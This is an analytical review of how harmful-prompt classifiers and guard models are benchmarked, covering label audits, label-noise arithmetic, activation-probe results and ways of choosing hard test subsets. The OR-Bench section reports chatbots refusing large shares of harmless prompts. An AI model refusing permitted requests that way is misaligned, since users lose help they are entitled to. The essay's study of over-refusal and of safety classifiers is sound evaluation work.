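*CourtGuard* sampled 1,785 items from eight test sets and used its system to judge them all under two published policies, one from OpenAI and one from the industry group MLCommons. When the system disagreed with a label, three people reviewed the case, and the label changed only if all three agreed with the system. The reviewers changed 22 of 150 labels from BeaverTails (14.67%) and 39 of 270 from ToxicChat (14.44%). Because the samples had balanced classes, the ToxicChat rate may not hold for the full dataset, where harmful prompts are much rarer.

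Many of the label changes in ToxicChat arose because the auditors judged the chatbot's answer while the original annotators had judged the user's prompt, not because the original labelling was careless. The two labels for an item can therefore differ and both be correct. For example, some answers in the sample were empty, and the auditors marked these items safe because an empty answer cannot help anyone do harm.

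*CourtGuard* attributes most of the BeaverTails changes to mismatched definitions too, but doesn't give a count for each cause. BeaverTails does have categories that the two policies lack, such as controversial political topics. The paper also attributes changes to labelling a question and answer together. This explanation is less convincing because the CourtGuard system also judges the answer in light of the question.

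The paper's examples suggest that crowdworkers also made ordinary mistakes. They labelled as unsafe an answer describing foxglove as a garden plant that is toxic in large amounts, and another saying that a pellet gun would probably hurt more than a BB gun. Neither answer encourages harm or clearly fits any of the 14 categories. The researchers probably chose clear examples, but mistakes may account for more of the 14.67% than their explanation suggests.

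The paper is inconsistent about what the changes mean. The researchers write in the appendix that a changed label does not imply that the original dataset was wrong, but elsewhere they describe the same changes as removing "label noise".

### One policy or several

Relabelling every dataset under one policy makes scores comparable across datasets. If a classifier then does worse on BeaverTails than on ToxicChat, the cause cannot be that the two datasets define harm differently. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* takes this approach furthest. Its dataset, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 items from nine sources, all relabelled using a single list of 15 categories. Three language models did the relabelling, and human experts settled cases where the models disagreed.

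Results on GuardZoo suggest that a guard model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how the dataset defines "unsafe". Without further training, Llama Guard 3 was 70.0% accurate at separating safe from unsafe items. After training on other GuardZoo items, it reached 88.2%, and six of the seven other guard models that the researchers trained this way also ended between 87% and 89%. Some of the gain must come from training on similar texts, but a model that has learned the new definitions also stops making "errors" that only reflected a different policy.

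The drawback is that relabelling discards the original annotators' judgement. In GuardZoo, a vote of three small commercial models replaces many of the labels that ToxicChat's researchers had agreed on. The paper calls the dataset "human-annotated", although models alone decided 62% of its labels. The other 38% are items on which the three models disagreed, either about whether the item was safe or about its exact categories, so this figure is not an error rate for the original datasets.

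By contrast, Hu (2026) rejects a universal policy in *Safety-Flag*. The benchmark takes about 200 items, with their original labels, from each of seven datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuard and Aegis. A fixed rule for each dataset converts those labels to "flag" or "do not flag". The benchmark's "ToxiChat" is a set of dialogues labelled for offensiveness, not the similarly named ToxicChat.

To check the conversion, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, without seeing the existing labels. Agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude, and agreement between the two models was 0.92. On a balanced sample, GPT-5.5 would have disagreed with about 8 of the 150 labels and Claude with about 10. Both rates are well below those in CourtGuard's audit, as one would expect if much of that audit's disagreement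 came from imposing an outside policy. But the samples differ, and 8 disagreements in 150 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 10%. With only 25 items per dataset, the check would also miss a problem confined to one of them.

Keeping the original labels creates a different problem, because the annotators weren't all answering the same question. In one of the seven datasets they judged whether an action is immoral, and in another whether a statement about a group of people is toxic. Hu gives the general-purpose models the same instruction for every item, so a model may lose points for not knowing which question the annotators answered. Hu ranks the models by a combined score, which is hard to interpret across such different datasets, but also reports results for each dataset so that no single conversion rule determines the ranking.

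An operator with a written policy learns more from items relabelled under that policy, while a researcher who wants to know how closely a classifier matches people's judgement needs the labels those people gave. Hu has published every model's verdict on every item, so anyone with another policy can relabel the items and recalculate the scores. Datasets that publish both the old and new labels would allow the same.

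### When a model corrects its own test

CourtGuard both selected the labels for review and competed on the corrected test. Because the auditors reviewed only labels that it disputed, almost every change turned one of its errors into a correct answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the audit for the version with two rounds of debate, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b:

| | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | ToxicChat, before | ToxicChat, after |
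|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard | 75% | 89% | 72% | 86% |
| WildGuard | 80% | 89% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 63% | 69% | 77% |

CourtGuard's score rose 14 points on each dataset, about the same as the percentage of labels that changed. On BeaverTails, its score rose to match WildGuard's, although its verdicts stayed the same.

The other two rows partly vindicate the audit. If a share c of the labels changes and a classifier agrees with a share a of the new ones, its accuracy rises by

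c(2a − 1)

WildGuard's gain of 11 points on ToxicChat therefore means that it matched the auditors on about 88% of the changed labels, and Llama Guard 4's gain of 8 points means about 78%. Models from other developers also matched most of the new labels, so the changes do not just reflect CourtGuard's quirks. However, the auditors saw CourtGuard's reasoning, which may have swayed them. The procedure also cannot find a mistake that CourtGuard shares with the original annotator.

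GuardZoo can miss labelling errors in a similar way. If three models each mislabel 10% of texts independently, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of them. But if half of each model's mistakes fall on the same texts, at least 5% of texts get a wrong label that no person reviews. A classifier trained on GuardZoo can learn those shared mistakes and score higher for repeating them.

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, most of the apparent benefit of label correction on BeaverTails came from correcting the test labels. BERT's accuracy rose from 88.4% when trained and tested on the original labels to 92.1% when trained and tested on the corrected ones. On test items whose labels the method had not changed, training on corrected labels raised accuracy only from 91.6% to 92.1%.

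A fairer audit would have people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or the model's predictions. The sample would include items on which the two agree. The students who relabelled prompts for AIMS did not see the original labels, but they relabelled only prompts that classifiers had found difficult.

### What 8% wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a balanced test has 8% of its labels wrong at random. A perfect classifier then scores 92%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A classifier with true accuracy a matches the correct labels when it is right and the wrong labels when it is wrong, so its score is

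0.92a + 0.08(1 − a) = 0.08 + 0.84a

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92.0% |
| 91% | 84.4% |
| 90% | 83.6% |

The better of the last two classifiers still comes out ahead on average, but its lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.84. If the two classifiers give different verdicts on 10% of texts, a test needs about 3,800 correctly labelled texts for the 95% margin of error to be as small as the 1-point lead. With 8% of labels wrong, it needs about 5,400 for the margin to match the smaller lead. WildGuardTest has 1,699 labelled prompts and AegisSafetyTest has 359, so neither is large enough to detect the lead reliably, even with perfect labels.

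If 90% and 91% are instead the scores on the flawed test, the formula gives true accuracies of 97.6% and 98.8%, so the first classifier makes twice as many mistakes as the second. A score well above 92% would be suspicious, since a classifier can get there only by luck or by reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

Wrong labels lower F1 more when harmful prompts are rare. If 8% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier has an F1 of 0.92 on the balanced test. If only 70 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, the same error rate puts a "harmful" label on about 74 harmless prompts, and the perfect classifier's F1 falls to 0.62.

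This assumes that label errors are random. Errors concentrated on the texts where two classifiers disagree can reverse their ranking. For example, two classifiers with true accuracies of 91% and 90% on 1,000 texts might disagree on 100 of them, with the better one right on 55 and the worse one right on 45. If ten of those 55 texts are mislabelled, the better classifier scores 90% and the worse one 91%.

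## The Geometry-Lite test: three human-labelled datasets as the hard subset

Researchers often use human-labelled datasets as the hard part of a test, even though wrong labels cause some of the difficulty. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested probes on seven public benchmarks. Before comparing methods, they named BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF the hard subset, describing them as "real-user, human-labeled, and preference-style safety data". The other four were WildJailbreak, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and JBB-Behaviors (the JailbreakBench prompts).

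The researchers named the subset in advance, so they could not pick the datasets on which their own probe did best. But that does not show that the three datasets are hard because of their human text or human labels.

### One distance per layer

The experiments used nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. Sim and Park ran each prompt through a model, stopped before it wrote an answer, and saved the activations for the prompt's last token at every layer. They reduced each layer's activations to a signed distance from a boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. The distance is positive if the prompt looks safe at that layer and negative if it looks unsafe.

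They calculated this distance in three ways. The simplest uses class means, the average activations of the safe and of the unsafe training prompts:

distance = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

A prompt 5 units from the unsafe average and 8 units from the safe average gets a signed distance of −3. The neighbour method finds the eight safe and eight unsafe training prompts most similar to the new prompt, then subtracts the average distance to the safe group from the average distance to the unsafe group. The fitted line is an ordinary probe, a weighted sum of the activations.

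A model with 32 layers therefore produces 32 distances per method. Geometry-Lite summarises each series in 13 numbers, giving 39 across the three methods. Seven of the 13 mainly describe position, such as the last distance, the lowest distance and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two measure movement towards the unsafe side between layers, and four describe the shape of the series, such as where it first crosses the boundary. If a model had five layers with distances of 2, 1, −1, −3 and −2, the last distance would be −2, the lowest −3 and the share of unsafe layers 60%. The total movement towards the unsafe side would be 5, and the first crossing would be at layer 3.

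The final score is a weighted sum of the 39 numbers. This last step has only 40 adjustable parameters, but the fitted lines it relies on have thousands of weights per layer, so the whole probe is less compact than its last step.

### Scores on familiar datasets

Sim and Park trained on 70% of the prompts from all seven benchmarks and tested on the other 30%, keeping variants of the same prompt in the same set. They repeated this with three random splits. The table shows averages over the nine models, with recall at three false-positive rates.

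| Geometry-Lite | AUROC | Recall at 5% | Recall at 3% | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 0.955 | 75.0% | 64.3% | 40.9% |
| Hard subset | 0.883 | 48.4% | 38.0% | 20.6% |

Recall fell much more noticeably than AUROC. At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe missed a quarter of unsafe prompts on the full test and more than half on the hard subset. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it was right on 88.6% of all test prompts and 80.0% of those in the hard subset. Given the sizes of the two tests, these figures imply that it was right on 96% of prompts from the other four benchmarks, so its error rate was about five times as high on the hard subset.

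Reading several layers helped. The best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.941 on the full test and 0.868 on the hard subset, and its recall at 5% was 5 to 6 points lower than Geometry-Lite's. But the 39-number summary contributed little. A simpler probe that combined the fitted-line distances from all layers scored 0.954 on the full test and 0.886 on the hard subset. Within Geometry-Lite, the 21 position numbers alone scored 0.954. Adding the other 18 corrected 108 of 23,481 predictions but made 62 correct ones wrong.

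Each test had only about 870 prompts, since the 23,481 predictions come from nine models and three splits. Roughly 400 of those prompts were in the hard subset. If half of those 400 were safe, a 1% false-positive rate would allow only two false alarms, so the figures in the last column are particularly uncertain.

Sim and Park do not report how they sampled the prompts or what share of each benchmark was unsafe. The shares matter because the AUROC for the full test compares prompts from different benchmarks with each other. If two datasets of equal size had 90% and 10% unsafe prompts, a classifier that only recognised which dataset a prompt came from would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the two combined. It would not distinguish safe from unsafe prompts within either dataset.

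### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Sim and Park also trained each probe on six benchmarks and tested it only on the seventh, which removes any benefit from recognising the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) similarly leaves out whole datasets. The table gives the AUROC for Geometry-Lite and for two simpler probes that combine all layers, one using fitted lines and the other using class means.

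| Benchmark left out | Main source of the prompts | Geometry-Lite | Fitted lines | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Researchers | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| WildJailbreak | Language models | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.920 |
| Do-Not-Answer | GPT-4, edited by researchers | 0.974 | 0.933 | 0.868 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Language models | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| JBB-Behaviors | Researchers and older datasets | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.937 |
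| ToxicChat | Real users | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails | Mostly red-teamers | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.733 |

Geometry-Lite's average AUROC on the three hard datasets fell from 0.883 when it trained on prompts from all of them to 0.821 when they were left out of training. Its recall fell from 48.4% to 29.1% at a 5% false-positive rate, and from 38.0% to 20.3% at 3%. Results also varied between models, with AUROC on ToxicChat ranging from 0.742 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.857 with the largest Llama.

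### Why class means can hold up better

When Sim and Park ran Geometry-Lite with only one kind of distance, fitted lines did much better than class means on familiar data, scoring 0.950 to 0.883 on the full test. On the hard datasets left out of training, class means did better, scoring 0.837 to 0.825. Recall there at a 5% false-positive rate was 37.5% for class means, 33.8% for fitted lines and 29.1% for all three methods together, so combining the methods lowered recall.

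An example with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose a higher score means more harmful, and a harmful request adds 2 to the first activation. A long prompt adds the same amount, up to 3, to both activations, and long prompts are equally common among safe and unsafe ones. The class averages differ only in the first activation, so a class-mean probe uses only that one. It ranks a harmless prompt long enough to score 3 above a short harmful one, which scores 2. A fitted line can subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels the effect of length and separates the classes perfectly.

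Suppose that many prompts in a new dataset contain pasted code, which adds 3 to the second activation only. The class-mean scores do not change. But the fitted line's correction, which helped in training, now lowers the score of a short harmful prompt with code to 2 − 3 = −1, below the 0 of an ordinary harmless prompt.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this tilt in fitted lines for probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. It recommends tilting the class-mean boundary too when the test data come from the same source as the training data, because the correction helps there. On unfamiliar statements, class means were about as accurate as fitted lines on larger models and less accurate on the smallest one, so the paper's tests do not show that class means generalise better. A class-mean probe can also learn a shortcut. If the harmful training prompts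 tend to be demands and the harmless ones questions, that difference shifts the averages as well.

Sim and Park support their explanation by measuring separation, the gap between the average safe and unsafe distances divided by the spread within the two classes. When they left out the hard datasets, separation fell from 2.80 on the training prompts to 0.85 on the new ones for fitted lines, and from 1.05 to 0.96 for class means.

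This contrast exaggerates how much separation the fitted lines lose on new datasets, because the 2.80 comes from the same prompts that were used to fit them. Elsewhere, Sim and Park report the separation on fresh prompts from familiar benchmarks, which converts to about 1.54 on the same scale for the full test and 1.07 for the hard subset. Most of the fall from 2.80 to 0.85 therefore already appears on fresh prompts from familiar benchmarks.

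The advantage of class means on the hard datasets also comes almost entirely from ToxicChat. The table above shows the class-mean probe ahead of the fitted-line probe by 0.078 on that dataset, and it scored higher on all nine models. The two probes are nearly level on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the fitted-line probe is ahead by 0.034 on BeaverTails. Outside the hard subset, class means do clearly better on JBB-Behaviors and clearly worse on Do-Not-Answer. These results give people who expect traffic like ToxicChat's a reason to try class means, but they don't show that class means generally work better on hard or human-labelled data.

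### What the recall means for 10,000 prompts

In ToxicChat, about 7.1% of prompts are toxic. A service with the same share would receive about 710 toxic prompts and 9,290 harmless ones in every 10,000. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would flag about 465 of the harmless prompts, whichever probe it used. The table shows how many of the 710 toxic prompts each probe would catch, based on its recall.

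| Source of the recall figure | Recall | Toxic prompts caught | Toxic prompts missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 75.0% | 533 | 177 | 53% |
| Hard subset, familiar | 48.4% | 344 | 366 | 43% |
| Hard datasets, left out | 29.1% | 207 | 503 | 31% |
| Same, class means only | 37.5% | 266 | 444 | 36% |

Flagging 5% of prompts at random would catch about 36 toxic ones, so even the third row is far better than chance. But a service that blocked every flagged prompt would block more than two harmless prompts for each toxic one, and would still miss 503 toxic prompts. Lowering the false-positive rate to 3% would reduce false alarms to 279, but would also reduce the number of toxic prompts caught to 144.

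The 29.1% is an average over the three hard datasets, not a result for ToxicChat alone, so these counts are only illustrative. They also depend on the operator knowing which threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate on the new traffic. A threshold set on older data may give a different rate.

### Is human data harder?

Geometry-Lite averaged 0.821 on the three hard datasets when they were left out and 0.956 on the other four. The two groups do not divide into human and synthetic data, so the gap does not show that human data is harder.

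XSTest is the easiest of the seven datasets for Geometry-Lite, a probe that separates its safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly even though people wrote them. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the 250 safe prompts by hand, using dictionaries and GPT-4 for ideas, and then made small changes to turn them into 200 unsafe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Each prompt is a single clear English question, without the slang, pasted text and half-finished requests found in real traffic.

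PKU-SafeRLHF is one of the three human-labelled datasets in the hard subset, but models wrote more than three-quarters of its prompts, and its annotators worked from GPT-4's suggestions. Geometry-Lite had an AUROC of 0.903 on it, higher than the 0.862 on JBB-Behaviors.

The safe half of JBB-Behaviors is a likely reason. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) matches each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business model with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used donations for personal gain. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether a chatbot should answer them.

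The same harmful requests are easier to detect among unrelated safe prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained a probe without JailbreakBench and tested it on JailbreakBench's harmful requests. Its AUROC was 0.962 when the safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The safe prompts may not explain the whole gap between 0.962 and 0.862, because that study used smaller models and a different probe, and Sim and Park's class-mean probe scored 0.937 on JBB-Behaviors.

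Mixing sources can also make a test trivial. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all ended in a full stop, while the prompts in Alpaca usually did not. A rule that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before testing any probe.

Even BeaverTails, the hardest of Sim and Park's seven benchmarks, can be easy to classify when the safe prompts come from a different dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined questions from a BeaverTails evaluation set with safe prompts from Alpaca. Probes on seven chat models were at least 99.2% accurate on new prompts from the same two sources. The same probes flagged only 10.5% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, so they had learned to tell the two collections apart more than to recognise harm. In the paper's tests on other pairs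 of collections, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

Difficulty therefore depends on both the combination of safe and unsafe prompts and the training data. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained without tricky safe prompts, wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Geometry-Lite separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly after training on the other six benchmarks, including WildJailbreak, which has many harmless prompts with alarming words.

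Sim and Park report an AUROC of 0.974 on Do-Not-Answer but do not state where their safe prompts came from. Calculating an AUROC requires safe examples, and *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) describes 939 questions that are all risky, because they are meant to test whether chatbots refuse. If the safe prompts came from an unrelated collection, the high score may partly reflect a difference in style between the safe and risky prompts.

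The ranking also depends on the probe. With class means, ToxicChat (0.877) is slightly easier than Do-Not-Answer (0.868), and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.906) is close to WildJailbreak (0.920). Of the three hard datasets, only BeaverTails ranks last or close to last with every method in the table.

### Labels for answers, a probe for prompts

BeaverTails may be hard because of how it is labelled rather than how people write. Its labels, like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, apply to a question and its answer together, but Geometry-Lite receives only the prompt. Of the three hard datasets, only ToxicChat has labels for prompts. Other researchers keep the answers when they use the BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF labels. *Granite Guardian*, for instance, uses both datasets to test how well a guard model judges responses.

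Sim and Park do not explain how they turned the answer labels into prompt labels, and different rules would produce different tests from the same data. They may have copied each pair's label to its question, which would give contradictory labels to any question with both safe and unsafe answers. They could instead have counted a question as unsafe if any of its answers was unsafe, or dropped the questions with mixed labels.

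Copied labels would make BeaverTails harder, but would not make a high score impossible. In the smaller release, 38% of the pairs belong to questions with mixed labels. Suppose each question has three answers, and the mixed questions are evenly divided between those with one unsafe answer and those with two. A classifier that scored each question by its share of unsafe answers would then have an AUROC of about 0.95. To do this, it would have to predict how often Alpaca answered a question badly, which is a different task from recognising a harmful request. Kadadekar's question-only classifiers reached at most 0.73 even after training on BeaverTails. Geometry-Lite's 0.763 without such training is not much higher, so the missing answers could explain much of its difficulty with BeaverTails.

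The PKU-SafeRLHF result suggests that Sim and Park did not simply copy the labels of the question-answer pairs onto the prompts. Models wrote most of the dataset's prompts to be harmful, yet only about half of the pairs are unsafe, so copying would label many harmful prompts safe. An AUROC of 0.903 would then be surprisingly high for a probe that had no access to the answers. The score would be easier to explain if Sim and Park had kept only the prompts whose answers all had the same label, or had added safe prompts from elsewhere, but this is unclear from the paper.

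ToxicChat does not have this problem and is the only one of the seven made up of real users' messages, so it is the best evidence in the experiment that real traffic is hard for a probe trained on other data. But it is one dataset from one website, and its labellers applied a definition of toxicity written for social media, so the 0.798 reflects an unfamiliar policy as well as unfamiliar writing.

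### A second comparison, from September 2026

*Safety Beyond the Interface* reports a similar gap with a different kind of probe. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi took the activations for the last token from the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and passed them to a small neural network with six layers. They report separate results for three datasets:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
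| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The three datasets have roughly similar shares of unsafe examples, so comparing F1 across them is more informative than comparing it between ToxicChat and a balanced set. The probe missed 1.5% of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and 18.6% in each of the other two datasets.

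However, the researchers left out WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, more than half of the dataset, because they wanted to detect harmful intent, not jailbreaks. The plain prompts are also easier to separate by phrasing. The 99.1% therefore shows only that a probe can separate GPT-4's plain harmful prompts from its plain harmless ones.

The labels help explain the lower scores. Based on the crowdworkers' agreement, one BeaverTails annotator would have an estimated F1 of about 83% against another's labels, almost the same as the probe's 82.7%. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes are therefore probably cases where people would also disagree. WildJailbreak's labels come from a filter and the instructions used to write the prompts, so they are more predictable, though not necessarily more correct. In Aegis 2.0, each prompt carries the label of the whole conversation, which a probe cannot always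 predict from the prompt alone.

The paper notes that BeaverTails labels responses and Aegis 2.0 labels prompts, but it describes the probe's input as a prompt throughout and does not state whether the BeaverTails input included the answers. It compares the probe's 82.7% with the scores of guard models that did receive the answers, including WildGuard at 84.4%. If the probe received only the questions, these scores are for different tasks.

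### Prompts that a probe is unsure about

Sim and Park also selected difficult prompts regardless of their source. For each model and split, they ranked the test prompts by how close the best single-layer probe's estimated probability of harm was to 0.5. They then tested every method on the closest 30%, or about 260 prompts, which they call the uncertainty slice.

| AUROC | Hard subset | Uncertainty slice |
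|---|---|---|
| Geometry-Lite | 0.883 | 0.826 |
| Fitted lines, all layers | 0.886 | 0.827 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.868 | 0.758 |
| Class means, all layers | 0.854 | 0.720 |

Every method in the table did worse on the slice than on the hard subset. Geometry-Lite's recall at a 5% false-positive rate was 33.5% on the slice and 48.4% on the hard subset. Selecting prompts by a probe's uncertainty therefore produced a harder test than selecting the three datasets, although the slice is also smaller and so can be more extreme. The main methods ranked in the same order when Sim and Park kept 20% or 50% of the prompts instead.

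The slice is unfair to the single-layer probe because it consists of the prompts on which that probe was least certain. This selection accounts for part of the probe's fall from 0.868 to 0.758. Comparing Geometry-Lite with the all-layer fitted lines is fairer, since neither was used to select the prompts, and their scores are almost the same. Class means did worst, so their advantage on unfamiliar ToxicChat prompts does not extend to ambiguous prompts from familiar sources.

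Sim and Park do not report which benchmarks the uncertain prompts came from. If most came from BeaverTails and ToxicChat, they would largely overlap with the hard subset. If many came from WildJailbreak or JBB-Behaviors, selecting hard test prompts by dataset would leave out many that are difficult for probes.

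## Other ways to choose the hard examples

Sim and Park chose hard prompts by dataset and by one probe's uncertainty. Other researchers have chosen them by whether chatbots fail on them, by a guard model's errors during training, by how they are written, or by how little they resemble the training data. "Hard" has a different meaning under each rule, and some of the rules also select mislabelled examples.

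### Prompts that several chatbots refuse

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. The Mixtral model wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each as five prompts that were meant to look suspicious but be harmless. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro then classified the rewritten prompts, and those that a majority classified as safe went into a set of 80,000. A small model without safeguards answered the rejected prompts, and a prompt was still included if the three models classified the answer as safe, so some of the prompt labels describe the response rather than the prompt.

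The hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, has 1,319 prompts, each refused by at least three models from a panel of large chatbots. The prompts all count as safe, so on their own they can measure only a classifier's false-positive rate. *OR-Bench* also includes about 600 harmful prompts, which show whether a model with few refusals is accurate or merely permissive:

| | On the panel | Refuses hard subset | Refuses harmful prompts |
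|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | Yes | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 91.0% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 88.0% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3, 70B | Yes | 37.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | Yes | 12.7% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 43.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | No | 3.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | No | 80.0% | 98.0% |

The first three models are very cautious and answer only 4%, 9% and 12% of the hard subset, so at least 75% of the subset must be prompts that all three refuse. Prompts therefore count as "hard" mostly because these three models refuse them.

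Whether the subset stays hard depends on how cautious later models are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improves on Claude 3 Opus because it refuses less than half as many of these prompts but almost as many harmful ones. Llama 3.1 refuses hardly any of them, but it also refuses fewer harmful prompts than Llama 3. Gemma 2, released after most of the panel, still refuses 80% of the subset. These models are all old now, and some newer guard models were trained on the data. Li and colleagues, for example, used OR-Bench to train GSPR.

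The labels are the weak point. Cui and colleagues compared the three-model vote with human judgements on 100 prompts and found that the vote labelled 16% of the harmful ones safe. Their percentages fit a sample with 25 harmful prompts, so the 16% is four mistakes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. They estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those labelled safe would be harmful.

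The hard subset probably has a much higher share of harmful prompts than the full set, because chatbots are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful. If 1.8% of the full set is harmful, it has 1,440 harmful prompts. To use invented refusal rates as an example, if at least three panel models refused half of those and 3% of the 78,560 safe ones, 720 harmful and 2,357 safe prompts would qualify as hard, making the hard subset 23% harmful. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may contain toxic or debatable prompts. One prompt labelled safe in the full set asks how to make street art while avoiding legal consequences.

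### How wrong labels gather among a classifier's errors

Any subset chosen by a model's failures also over-represents mislabelled items. If 50 of 1,000 test items (5%) are mislabelled, and a classifier gives the right answer on 95% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled items, it will on average make 47.5 real mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled items and contradict the wrong label on 47.5 of the other 50. Half of its 95 apparent errors are then label errors.

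In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong and the classifier's true accuracy is a, the share of its apparent errors that are label errors is

e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·(1 − a))

With 5% of labels wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Label errors among apparent errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

When a classifier is used to choose the hard examples, a better classifier produces a subset with a larger share of wrong labels. A perfect classifier would score 50% on a hard test made up of the 95 apparent errors above.

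Requiring several models to fail makes this worse. Suppose three classifiers are each 95% accurate and all three share half of their mistakes. All three fail on about 24 of the correctly labelled items and contradict about 45 of the wrong labels, so label errors make up about 65% of the subset. If their mistakes were independent, nearly every item in the subset would be mislabelled.

### Examples that a model sometimes gets wrong

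A guard model's own errors can also help identify hard examples. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on about 127,000 examples from WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, with reasoning that GPT-4o had written to fit each label. The model then answered each example several times with some randomness, and examples that received both right and wrong verdicts counted as hard. A second round of training taught the model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one on these examples. Examples that the model got wrong more often received more weight, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

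This rule leaves out the examples that the model always gets wrong. Some of those are the most difficult ones, but many are probably mislabelled. If the model matches the label with probability q on each of k independent tries, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

which stays the same when q and 1 − q change places. A model that is right 95% of the time matches a correct label with q = 0.95 and a wrong one with q = 0.05, so with four tries both kinds of example have a 19% chance of selection. If 5% of all labels are wrong, about 5% of the selected ones are too, compared with half when the subset consists of one classifier's errors. The weighting raises their influence to about 7%, because the model usually contradicts a wrong label and the rule treats this as a sign of difficulty.

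Real examples vary more than this, and a mislabelled example is more likely to give mixed results if it is borderline than if it is clear. The first round of training also used the same labels, so if the model memorised some of the wrong ones, those examples no longer look hard.

The second round helped a little. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average F1 over tests of prompts, answers and refusals rose from 83.3 to 84.0. For the smallest model it rose from 81.0 to 82.0, although its F1 on prompts fell from 78.6 to 77.2. The hard examples must be selected again for each new model, because the selection differs by model, with about 23,000 training pairs for the smallest and 15,000 for the largest.

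Some other training methods select examples in the same way without naming the practice. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has a guard model attempt each example several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts matches the label, its reward is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. If all four match, or none does, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the example.

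Liu and colleagues also examined GuardReasoner's apparent errors on its test sets. Three annotators relabelled a sample of them after seeing the model's verdict and explanation. The table shows F1 on prompts before and after the correction:

| | Six tests, before | Six tests, after | OpenAI's 2022 set, before | OpenAI's 2022 set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 81.1 | 89.9 | 72.0 | 83.4 |
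| GPT-4o with reasoning | 78.0 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 79.7 | 77.7 |

The gap between GuardReasoner's score and a perfect score fell by nearly half, about as expected from the example of 1,000 items. But the other two models gained far less, and on OpenAI's set, correcting the labels moved GuardReasoner from well behind Llama Guard 3 to well ahead. This audit has the same weaknesses as CourtGuard's, so some of the changes may reflect persuasion more than mistakes in the original labels.

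### Disguised prompts scored separately

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's errors by selecting prompts by their form. Rao and colleagues report separate scores for the plain and disguised prompts in WildGuardTest, the human-labelled test split of WildGuardMix:

| F1 on prompts | Plain | Disguised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
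| Aegis, permissive | 77.9 | 62.9 | 15.0 |
| Aegis, defensive | 82.0 | 74.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 11.8 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 6.2 |

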